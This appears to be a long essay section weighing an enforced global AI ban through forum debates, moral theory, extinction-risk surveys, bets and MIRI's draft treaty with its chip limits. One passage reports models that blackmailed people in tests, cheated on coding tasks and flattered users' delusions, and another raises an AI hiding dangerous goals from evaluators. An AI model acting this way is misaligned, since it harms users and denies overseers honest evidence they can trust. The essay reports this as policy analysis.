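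A commenter called lilly sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI, to see how outsiders would react. All four wanted development to slow down or wanted more safeguards. Two thought the article was overdone and skipped steps, and one of those two could not see why an AI would want people's atoms. The sample was tiny, and lilly's summary gives no sign that any of the friends commented on airstrikes or nuclear war, so the test, like the White House exchange, is weak evidence of how people would react to the policy.

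### Countries that never signed

The demand to strike countries outside the treaty caused more alarm. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that bombing a country that had never signed a treaty could not count as enforcing it. A LessWrong reader compared the policy to a robber's demand for "your money or your life," because a group of countries would tell everyone else how many chips they could own.

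One defender compared AI to biological weapons. The defender argued that if a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then openly built such weapons, the members might well respond, possibly with military force, but expected countries to try diplomacy and economic sanctions first. On the forum, the original objection received 27 points and this reply received 30.

Another reader cited Osirak and a second Israeli airstrike, which destroyed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But a further comment pointed out that Syria, like Iraq, had no nuclear weapons. Nobody was proposing to bomb Russia, which does have them, for invading Ukraine. The precedents therefore suggest that a strike on a weak country is feasible, but they are little evidence of whether the policy would work against the countries most able to build a superintelligence.

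One commenter who was fairly comfortable with the proposal raised a different problem. People usually know which authority can make laws within a country, but there is no comparable rule for when a group of countries may make laws for the world. The commenter asked whether NATO alone could threaten China, and whether NATO and China together could threaten Russia. The op-ed did not specify a minimum number of members or a process for giving an alliance this authority.

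### What a 30-year halt would teach

Yudkowsky had suggested that making superintelligence safe could take at least 30 years. A skeptic on LessWrong doubted that people would learn much in that time if nobody could build advanced AI, because engineers usually learn from failures and a ban would prevent them. The skeptic asked for an example of good engineering or good government that had developed without such feedback. A defender of the halt could not think of one, but argued that the time would also help governments agree on rules and spread them to other countries.

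The skeptic also thought a halt would save humanity only if superintelligence is difficult but possible to control and countries cooperate, a combination the skeptic considered very unlikely. If control is impossible, a halt only delays extinction, and if control is easy, a halt achieves nothing. But nobody knows how difficult control is, so the case where it is difficult but possible could just as well be the most likely one. Even a 30-year delay would be worth a great deal to the eight billion people who got to live through it.

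Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a more technical version of the objection in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on, and that a pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which they could already control fairly well. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that the handful of safety researchers he had asked were still fully occupied with GPT-4. The sample was small, but it suggests that a pause at that point would not have left safety researchers short of work.

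In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the prominent safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a similar policy without discussing the op-ed. He believed that a lasting, enforced worldwide pause that also covered new computing hardware would reduce the danger. But he thought it would be hard to achieve and have major drawbacks, so he did not want it to be the only option. He preferred that companies commit in advance to stopping if tests revealed specific dangers before adequate protections were ready. He thought very good commitments of this kind, backed by international regulation, might reduce the risk by a factor of ten.

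A commenter found that figure hard to believe, and estimated that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60 percent to 50 percent, mainly because safety might be too difficult for some extra years of research to make the difference. This is a personal guess, but it shows that someone can share most of Yudkowsky's fear and still expect a ban to achieve little.

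Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist who disclosed financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, was more willing to stop. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if the decision were his, "the world would pause now," though he was less sure about a pause that covered only part of the world. He also admitted that even decades of hard work might not be enough to prepare.

### The lives lost to delay

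The LessWrong skeptic also argued that someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and thinks only superintelligence can cure aging, would regard a 30-year ban as "mass manslaughter, maybe mass murder." The skeptic estimated that between 1.9 billion and 3.8 billion people would die from aging in that time.

Both figures are too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 1.8 billion over 30 years. Roughly two-thirds of those deaths, about 1.2 billion, are from causes linked to aging. That number will rise as the world's population gets older, perhaps to 1.6 billion if total deaths average 80 million a year. To reach 3.8 billion, aging would have to kill about 127 million people a year, twice the current number of deaths from all causes.

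Even 1.2 billion deaths would be an enormous loss, but whether they outweigh the benefit of a ban depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would end aging at once, that an unsafe one would kill everybody, and that a ban would lower the chance of an unsafe one from 60 percent to 50 percent. Among the eight billion people alive today, the expected number of deaths without the ban is 4.8 billion. With the ban, 1.2 billion people die of aging while they wait and the other 6.8 billion then face a 50 percent risk, so the expected total is 4.6 billion, slightly fewer than without it.

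If the ban instead lowered the risk from 20 percent to 10 percent, the totals would be 1.6 billion deaths without it and about 1.9 billion with it. The ban would then cause more deaths than it prevented, even though it removed the same ten percentage points of risk. These calculations favor the skeptic by assuming that AI would cure aging immediately and that human researchers would make no progress without it. They also leave out everyone not yet born, whom the skeptic's opponent counted equally with people alive today.

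Readers differed over what they wanted in return for waiting. One, aged 53, expected to die before AI could help and supported a halt anyway. Another opposed the ban but offered to support it in exchange for far more money for research on extending life and raising human intelligence. In Nozick's terms, this reader wanted compensation from the people whom the ban would make safer. Someone replied that nearly everyone working on AI safety already favored funding the life-extension research, but doubted that those people were in a position to make such a trade.

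In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) questioned the usual argument for delaying AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had reasoned that because humanity might settle the galaxies, even a delay of ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Barnett objected that this treats people alive today as replaceable, as if nothing would be lost when they died and a new population took their place.

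Nozick, who insisted that each person has only one life to lead, would probably have sympathized with the objection to sacrificing people alive today for future galaxies. But anyone who holds that objection also has reason to share Soares's complaint against the AI companies.

### Fear of a world police state

Barnett's essay was part of the Effective Altruism Forum's September 2023 debate about pausing AI. He put the chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10 and 50 percent. A pause meant to be short could become permanent. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, for example, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant.

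Barnett thought the restrictions would have to become harsher as training became cheaper. By one estimate, the computation needed to train a human-level AI might already have cost only about $1 million, if anyone had known how to use it. The price of computing halves every two or three years. In one branch of AI, better methods also halved the computation needed every nine months, a rate that would reduce it about 10,000-fold in ten years. A ban would therefore eventually have to cover small laboratories and even research papers. He concluded that only a "global police state" could plausibly sustain it for more than a few decades.

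He would have accepted even that if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think anyone had shown that it was. He noted that GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult, although Yudkowsky and others had once argued that human values would be very hard to convey to a machine. Yudkowsky's main worry in the op-ed, however, is that an AI could understand what people value without caring about it.

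Belrose opposed a global pause even if governments could achieve one. She thought the institutions needed to enforce it would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny," which she considered a separate threat to humanity's future.

Barnett observed that effective altruists, especially around San Francisco, often had libertarian leanings. Most of those he knew wanted to relax government control of nuclear energy, even though much of the public feared nuclear power, but many made an exception for AI. He thought their arguments were too weak to justify that exception. He preferred to start from a presumption in favor of innovation, though he was open to compulsory liability insurance and to licenses for deploying powerful systems.

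One reader replied that governments and their citizens would give up a pause before accepting totalitarianism. Alexander agreed, and called it "silly" to worry about a world dictatorship, because the usual problem with global treaties is that countries refuse to sign them or they don't work. He expected people who disliked AI to turn against a ban once it affected their laptops. Barnett answered that if an indefinite pause was that unrealistic, nobody should campaign for one. He added that most bans can tolerate exceptions, but this one would fail if somebody could train the AI in Switzerland.

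If, as Alexander predicted, people abandon the ban when it becomes intrusive, they will avoid a police state but still face superintelligence. He guessed that even drastic limits on computing could delay advanced AI by at most 30 years, from 2040 to 2070. Thirty years was also Yudkowsky's lowest estimate of how long the safety research might take.

Alexander also tried to reassure "regulation-skeptical libertarians" that regulators usually fail by stopping too much. He claimed that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, because the commission had stopped anyone from building plants. But a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, though it released little radiation, and several plants already under construction opened after 1975. The commission did make new plants rare, but strict regulation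 did not prevent every serious failure at existing ones.

He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. But he thought that without AI, humanity had a better than even chance of dying out or falling into severe decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He therefore did not want a permanent ban. He was willing to consider a pause while governments set up a regulator, or a short one just before AI became dangerous, if anyone could identify that point.

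David Manheim, another participant, thought the two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen and much less about what they valued. His view fits the test Yudkowsky set himself in 2011, since people who disagree about facts can say what evidence would change their minds. It fits less well with the argument about aging, which was partly about how much future people matter.

### From the threads to the book

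Comments and invited essays cannot show what rationalists as a whole thought, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write. Few commenters gave their politics, so it is unclear from the threads whether libertarians judged the ban differently from everyone else. LessWrong's moderators sent arguments about the basics of AI risk to a separate thread, which probably made readers of the op-ed seem more united about the danger than they were. According to Alexander, everyone in the September debate thought AI was dangerous, so the debate left out people who rejected that premise.

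The same disagreement returned when Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025. A critic on LessWrong put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent. The critic expected readers to see the book as a demand for a total shutdown, and preferred many technical and political measures that would each help a little. Like Mowshowitz two years earlier, the critic took the danger seriously but did not accept that a ban was the only hope.

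Alexander was still defending a pause in 2026. In *Open Thread 427* (2026), he agreed that there were good objections to it, but complained that most public debate never reached them because opponents kept assuming that one country would have to stop alone. Yudkowsky had asked for a worldwide ban from the beginning. Another supporter conceded that year that a pause in 2023 might have come too early, and that people might then have thought it pointless and refused to stop again later, but considered this much less likely in 2026.

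## How likely must extinction be?

In 2023 a LessWrong reader who put the chance of ruin from AI at about 1 percent called the dispute over the op-ed "ultimately a question of probabilities." The reader wrote that nearly everyone would agree Yudkowsky's proposals were "deranged" if the risk was about 1 percent, and that everyone would join a crusade against thinking machines if it was 50 percent or more. Another reader replied that 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research.

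Research is much safer than airstrikes, so this reply is not enough to defend the op-ed. Whether 80 million expected deaths justify the ban depends on how many of those deaths the ban would prevent and how many it might cause.

### What a ban might save and cost

Four numbers are enough for a rough comparison:

- p is the chance that AI kills everyone if there is no ban.
- r is the share of that risk the ban removes.
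- c is the chance that enforcing the ban starts a war that would not otherwise happen.
- D is the number of people who die in that war.

With eight billion people alive, the ban would save an expected p × r × 8 billion lives and cause an expected c × D deaths. Suppose it would halve the risk of extinction (r = 0.5), and enforcing it has a 5 percent chance (c) of starting a war that kills one billion people (D). The ban would then cause an expected 50 million deaths. If the risk without a ban (p) is 1 percent, it would save an expected 40 million lives and do slightly more harm than good. If p is 10 percent, it would save an expected 400 million, eight times the expected deaths.

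On these assumptions the ban breaks even at about 1.2 percent, much closer to the reader's 1 percent than to 50. But nobody knows r, c or D, and less favorable guesses raise the break-even point a lot. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption alone and then all three together. The simple sum counts every war death against the ban, even though some of those people would otherwise have died in the extinction, and the table also corrects for this.

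| Assumptions | Expected deaths from war | Chance of extinction at which the ban breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| The ban halves the risk, with a 5% chance of a war that kills 1 billion | 50 million | 1.2% |
| The ban removes only a tenth of the risk | 50 million | 6% |
| The war kills 5 billion | 250 million | 6% |
| The chance of war is 50% | 500 million | 12% |
| All three changes at once | 2.5 billion | 82% |

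*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's own estimate as above 95 percent. At that level even the bottom row favors the ban, because most of the people who died in the war would have died anyway. This is why he could contemplate bombing a Russian data center even if Russia were certain to respond with nuclear weapons. For anyone who thinks extinction is less likely, r matters as much as p. The reader who expected a strong treaty to lower the risk from 60 percent to 50 in effect assumed an r of about 17 percent.

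The sum leaves out people not yet born. Extinction would prevent all of their lives, whereas the survivors of a war could rebuild. At a 1 percent risk of extinction, counting one more generation of eight billion would double the ban's benefit to 80 million lives, and the ban would pass the test under the original assumptions. Someone who counts every possible descendant would favor the ban at almost any probability, unless it endangered the distant future, such as by leading to permanent tyranny. The sum also omits poverty, lost freedom and the deaths caused by delaying medical progress. Someone who expects AI to cure aging could put those deaths at more than a billion.

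### Rights that hold up to a point

A believer in side constraints could accept every number in the table and still deny that the lives saved would justify killing a technician at a data center. The chance that the ban prevents extinction is p × r. If the risk is 1 percent and the ban would halve it, that chance is one in 200, so in 199 cases out of 200 the technician's death would not have saved humanity. At a 10 percent risk, with the same halving, it would not have done so in 19 cases out of 20.

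A moral theory is deontological if it judges acts by rules or rights and not only by results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes six ways for such a theory to handle catastrophes, and finds only two of them very plausible. One is to keep the rule whatever happens, which in this case means even if the result is human extinction. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish."

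The other is threshold deontology, which holds that rights must be respected unless doing so would have sufficiently dire results, in which case the right act depends on the results. The encyclopedia's example is torturing an innocent person to find a hidden nuclear device. A threshold deontologist might permit this to save a thousand lives but not to save two.

The remaining answers would give little guidance to a government deciding whether to bomb a data center. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for instance, thought that such horrors lie beyond morality and that people faced with them simply act.

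The usual objection to a threshold is that nobody can justify putting it in one place rather than another, such as at a thousand lives and not nine hundred or two thousand. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) attributes to the legal scholar Larry Alexander the worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc and arbitrary," added to a theory only to escape counterexamples. Alexander also noticed a strange consequence. If a group in danger is one person short of the threshold, a rescuer could drag one more person into danger, and would then be allowed to kill an innocent to save them all.

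Many useful lines are arbitrary. A voting age of 18 is hard to defend against 17 or 19, but infants clearly should not vote. Certain extinction would also be a clear case. A threshold deontologist would not need to know exactly where the line was, because eight billion deaths would exceed any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed.

Some versions of the theory use a sliding scale: the worse the violation, the greater the catastrophe needed to excuse it. A sliding scale suits the op-ed because its measures differ so much in severity. Making companies register their chips is a small intrusion, seizing a data center is a larger one, and killing the people inside is far worse. A libertarian could accept registration at a low probability of extinction and still reject airstrikes at a much higher one.

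The encyclopedia warns, however, that a sliding scale may amount to comparing totals with extra weight on the harm one does oneself. Someone who thinks causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent ten would count the 50 million expected war deaths as 500 million. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the risk were at least about 12 percent, instead of 1.2 percent. This seems less like making an exception to a right than like requiring a greater benefit to justify violating it.

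### Whether a small chance is a catastrophe

These theories mostly concern disasters that are sure to happen unless somebody acts. Cook, who defends a threshold view, describes the cases as events that "could only and certainly be prevented" by violating a constraint. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) report in *Deontological ethics* that some deontologists would allow overriding a constraint, especially when nothing else would avoid catastrophe. An AI ban may not meet either condition, because AI might not kill anyone, the ban might fail, and a less violent measure might have worked.

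One way to extend the theory to uncertain harms is to multiply the number of possible deaths by their probability. A 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths would then count as 80 million deaths and easily pass the threshold. But if the threshold were one million lives, a one-in-8,000 chance of extinction would also reach it, and a state could override rights to prevent an event that almost certainly would not happen. Rights would then offer little protection against a government that readily imagines catastrophes.

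Another way is to ignore any chance below some minimum. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this makes it much harder to decide rationally, partly because the answer then depends on how people describe the danger. Suppose the minimum is 1 percent and four laboratories each have a 0.6 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone following the rule would ignore each laboratory's risk taken separately but count the industry's combined risk of about 2.4 percent. They would also treat a 0.9 percent risk as no worse than one in a billion.

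The people who carry out the ban face the same difficulty. They might warn a data center's staff to leave and still be unsure whether somebody remained inside. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) discusses a common proposal for such cases, which permits an act if the chance of violating a constraint is below some threshold. Tarsney points out that it is unclear where that threshold would come from, or why it should be one number rather than another.

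Criminal law offers a more practical model. Police can question someone on suspicion, but they need better evidence to make an arrest, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to send anyone to prison. A state acting against AI would similarly need a higher and better-supported estimate of extinction risk for each more violent measure. A 10 percent estimate based on strong evidence might justify stronger measures than a 30 percent estimate that is mostly guesswork.

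### What people have estimated

The 0.38 percent figure that one commenter used to price Soares's apocalypse insurance came from a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to Hadshar, who described the tournament with its organizers, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October of that year, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. They estimated the likelihood of various threats to humanity. The figure was the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts' median was 3 percent.

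On the original assumptions, these two answers lead to opposite decisions. The ban would save 15 million expected lives at 0.38 percent and 120 million at 3 percent, but lose 50 million in both cases. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, notes that the organizers paid participants to persuade one another and that few changed their minds. Even the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 percent to 12 percent.

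Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the organizers reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that both groups had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to treat the 0.38 percent estimate as out of date, since someone who expects AI to improve slowly will also expect less danger from it. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

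Later surveys have mostly produced higher estimates, though often for different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' answers depended heavily on whether AI would match or surpass the best humans at nearly everything by 2030. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked large language models a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers.

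| When | Who answered | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 people concerned with existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
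| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| November 2026 | 241 language models | Same as the 2023 researchers | 10% |

Only the 2022 answers can be used directly as p in the sum. Disempowerment could leave everybody alive, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. Some studies use even looser definitions. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but $100 billion in damage was enough to count as catastrophic. Citing that result in favor of airstrikes would badly misuse it.

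The answers also depend on who chooses to respond. The 59 respondents had come to a gathering about existential risk, so their median of 25 percent is unsurprising. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average of about 50 percent before it began, compared with 16 percent among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such events. The Harvard question also specified that AI development would be unimpeded, and it was asked after two more years of rapid progress.

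The language models agreed closely, with nine in ten answering between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect published polls. An official who cited both the researchers and the models would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the estimate of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, below 0.01 percent, roughly a ten-thousandth of Yudkowsky's. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from people who have worked at the leading laboratories. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than 10 percent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation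 or a coordinated slowdown. These three researchers know the technology well, but people who speak out are not a representative sample of their profession.

Most of the group estimates fall between 1 percent and 50 percent, the range where the moral theories disagree most. A 5 percent chance of extinction would be enough for someone who compares totals on the original assumptions, but probably not for a libertarian who wants strong evidence of a likely disaster before anyone kills a technician.

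### The bet on the end of the world

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, so some economists would rather see people bet. Caplan announced a bet with Yudkowsky in January 2017. He paid Yudkowsky $100 up front because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if ordinary humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on that date.

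Doubling $100 in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5 percent a year after inflation, and Caplan described the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. If he could have earned 2 percent a year elsewhere, he would have had $129 in 2030 instead of $200. The bet therefore leaves him better off if humanity survives and no worse off if it doesn't, since he couldn't use either sum. So if he meant to save the money anyway, he should take the bet whether he thinks the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 60 percent.

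The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. Nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either, so Yudkowsky could have got the same protection from an ordinary loan, probably at a lower rate. Yudkowsky explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and that he hoped to use Caplan's winning streak to humanity's advantage. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong belief about 2030.

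The bet also combines the questions of whether a dangerous superintelligence will exist by 2030 and whether it would kill everyone. In 2008, one of Caplan's readers made a more informative bet. He paid Yudkowsky $10 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives after someone builds a superintelligence that does not share human goals. Even so, a person who expects to be dead when a bet comes due has little reason to care about losing it.

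A writer on LessWrong suggested betting on policies instead, such as whether the United States will pass a moratorium on data centers. A pessimist who wins that bet can expect to live long enough to spend the money. But pessimists would accept poor odds on a moratorium because money is worth more to them if it passes, so the odds would not cleanly measure anyone's fear of extinction. A commenter added that staking $100 on a moratorium also offers $100 to whoever can stop it from passing.

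### Who should decide on the number

If surveys disagree and bets reveal little, somebody still has to choose an estimate before a state can act on it, and a government that wants emergency powers has an obvious reason to choose a high one. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles. People could at least check that belief by searching for the weapons, whereas spies who find a cluster of GPUs still can't tell how likely it is to kill everyone.

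In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities at all. They write that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who relies on a forecast must be able to explain it to the people it affects, and they see only three ways to do so:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no species has yet built a superintelligence.
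- **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable model of AI and the governments that regulate it.
- **The forecaster's judgment.** People might trust someone with a good record, but a record of predicting elections may not carry over to extinction.

They add that forecasters' track records are especially poor for identifying people who exaggerate rare dangers. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. By one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

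Yudkowsky had used an asteroid to make the opposite point, writing in a 2016 reply to Caplan that if telescopes showed a giant asteroid heading for Earth, centuries of rising living standards would be no reason to relax. He is right that a known cause should outweigh a general trend. But any astronomer could check the asteroid's path, and Yudkowsky conceded that the laws governing AI would seem less clear to many other people than to him.

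A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safe. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that the danger is negligible. It is a weaker argument for state force, because "we cannot rule it out" would justify force against almost any new technology.

Supporters of a treaty have tried to show that the belief is widely shared. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from Yudkowsky's institute, cites Bengio's 20 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome and the 10 to 25 percent given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at everything. These figures show serious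 concern, but they are far below Yudkowsky's near-certainty and do not all refer to extinction. Someone who relies on them has to justify the ban at a risk of 10 or 20 percent, without using arguments that require near-certainty.

The laboratories know the most about their systems but have commercial reasons to understate or exaggerate the danger. It would be better to separate the people who estimate the risk from those who gain money or power from the answer. An independent panel could include skeptics, define the outcome precisely and publish its reasons along with the full range of its estimates. It would still need a rule for handling disagreement among its members. If they were as divided as AI experts were in 2022, a government would put the risk at 12 percent or more if it followed the most worried quarter, but at 0.25 percent or less if it followed the least worried quarter.

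### Whether evidence could change it

A panel would also need to know what evidence should raise or lower its estimate. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have never given a clear answer. The three have an interest in the matter because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that already exist, and do not demand a murderous superintelligence as proof.

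Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from those systems. The online appendix to their book describes models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or encouraged users' delusions, which they take as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his colleagues answer that humans also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the behavior better fits human-like drives. But human-like drives are not very reassuring either. As one reader replied, a single human who became superintelligent might also be a disaster, simply because he wanted different things from everyone else.

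Barnett and his colleagues have a stronger objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness proves little, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and his colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is imperfect, since people have long experience of coworkers and nobody trained the coworker to appear harmless. But if bad behavior confirms the theory and good behavior never counts against it, the estimate of extinction risk can only go up, and a state that used it to justify its powers would never have to give them up.

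One reader defended the book by arguing that some dangerous behavior would appear only once AI became much more capable, and that a sound argument can show a risk before any experiment does. Another commenter, on LessWrong, argued that two theories are equally testable if they predict the same events until a superintelligence either kills everyone or does not. Someone answered that a prophet who sets no date can never be proven wrong, while a person who denies the prophecy can be. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that the useful tests are of the argument's steps rather than its conclusion.

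In his 2016 reply to Caplan, Yudkowsky set out some of those steps. He claimed that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, that it would want resources whatever its goal, and that its abilities might grow very quickly. He asked Caplan which of these claims he denied. Barnett and his colleagues mainly dispute the one about speed. They expect AIs to spend a long time at a middle stage, when they would be like Microsoft, hard to shut off but unable to conquer the world. Developers could then find and correct failures, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

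Researchers can observe how quickly abilities grow and whether the safety methods that work on one generation of AI still work on the next. A panel could announce in advance how many successes would lower its estimate of extinction risk, and by how much. Yudkowsky would object that an AI with dangerous goals would hide them until it was almost sure of winning, so it would produce the same run of successes. A panel that accepted this objection could learn little from watching AIs behave well and would have to wait until researchers could read an AI's goals from its inner workings.

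## Could a ban be enforced without an unlimited state?

Someone who accepts a high estimate of the danger may still reject a ban if only a police state could enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in their 2025 book that their measures would change little in most people's daily lives. Thierer expected worldwide surveillance, and Matthew Barnett expected a global police state if the ban lasted more than a few decades. Much of this disagreement is about facts: how much computing power a dangerous AI needs, how quickly that amount falls, and how many people the authorities would have to watch.

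The op-ed gave no figures. Four MIRI researchers provided some in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement with fifteen articles. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the draft for general readers. The researchers call the numbers their best guesses and do not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon.

### Sixteen chips

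The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to open the code and data to inspectors and get written approval from an American and a Chinese official at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. The 2023 pause letter would have allowed runs up to the level of GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 operations, so the draft's ceiling is less than a tenth as high. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them extensively.

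Outsiders cannot easily count a computer's operations, so the draft regulates chips. It measures capacity in H100s, an Nvidia chip that MIRI estimates has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have the capacity of roughly 50 to 160 home computers. The 2025 book had set the limit at eight advanced GPUs, and according to the draft, its own limit may have to come down to eight too. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centers could stay where they are, while smaller clusters over the limit would move into monitored buildings. Their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

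Under the timetable, governments would find every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. The largest are hard to hide, because 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines. To find the small ones, officials would use sales records, interviews with technicians, informers inside companies and sting operations in which they posed as chip dealers. Smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, by the paper's estimate. Even the lower number would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16, each just small enough to escape registration.

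The book's claim about daily life therefore looks right for most people at the start of the ban, because few own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. But the methods for finding small clusters are largely those police use against drug dealers, and Yudkowsky himself uses the ban on marijuana as his example of government failure.

### Watching the researchers

The agreement also restricts research, which would greatly affect some people's lives. The restrictions cover better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would decide which restricted topics to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

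Each country would create or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment and place auditors inside organizations they considered risky. A footnote in the draft suggests that governments might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

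The number of people involved would depend on where officials draw the line. By one estimate, the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Some 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, about a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and at least several million have some technical knowledge of AI. A small agency could interview 5,000 people a year, but keeping track of a million would require something much closer to what Thierer feared.

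Some of the American precedents cited for restricting research are discouraging. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret by default, even when a private citizen works it out independently. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb. Until 1996, arms-export rules treated encryption as a weapon. Encryption now protects online banking, so a libertarian could cite those rules as an example of officials restricting the wrong research.

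The paper calls such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but includes them because a limit on chips would not work for long without them.

### A ceiling that has to fall

Yudkowsky wrote that the ceiling would have to fall as training methods improved, and later research suggests how fast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on one scale to compare models from different years. According to Epoch AI's summary of the same name, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

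Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^26 operations because it thinks anything more capable would be too dangerous. To keep out the same systems, it would have to cut the ceiling by a factor of six each year, to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 5 × 10^23 after three.

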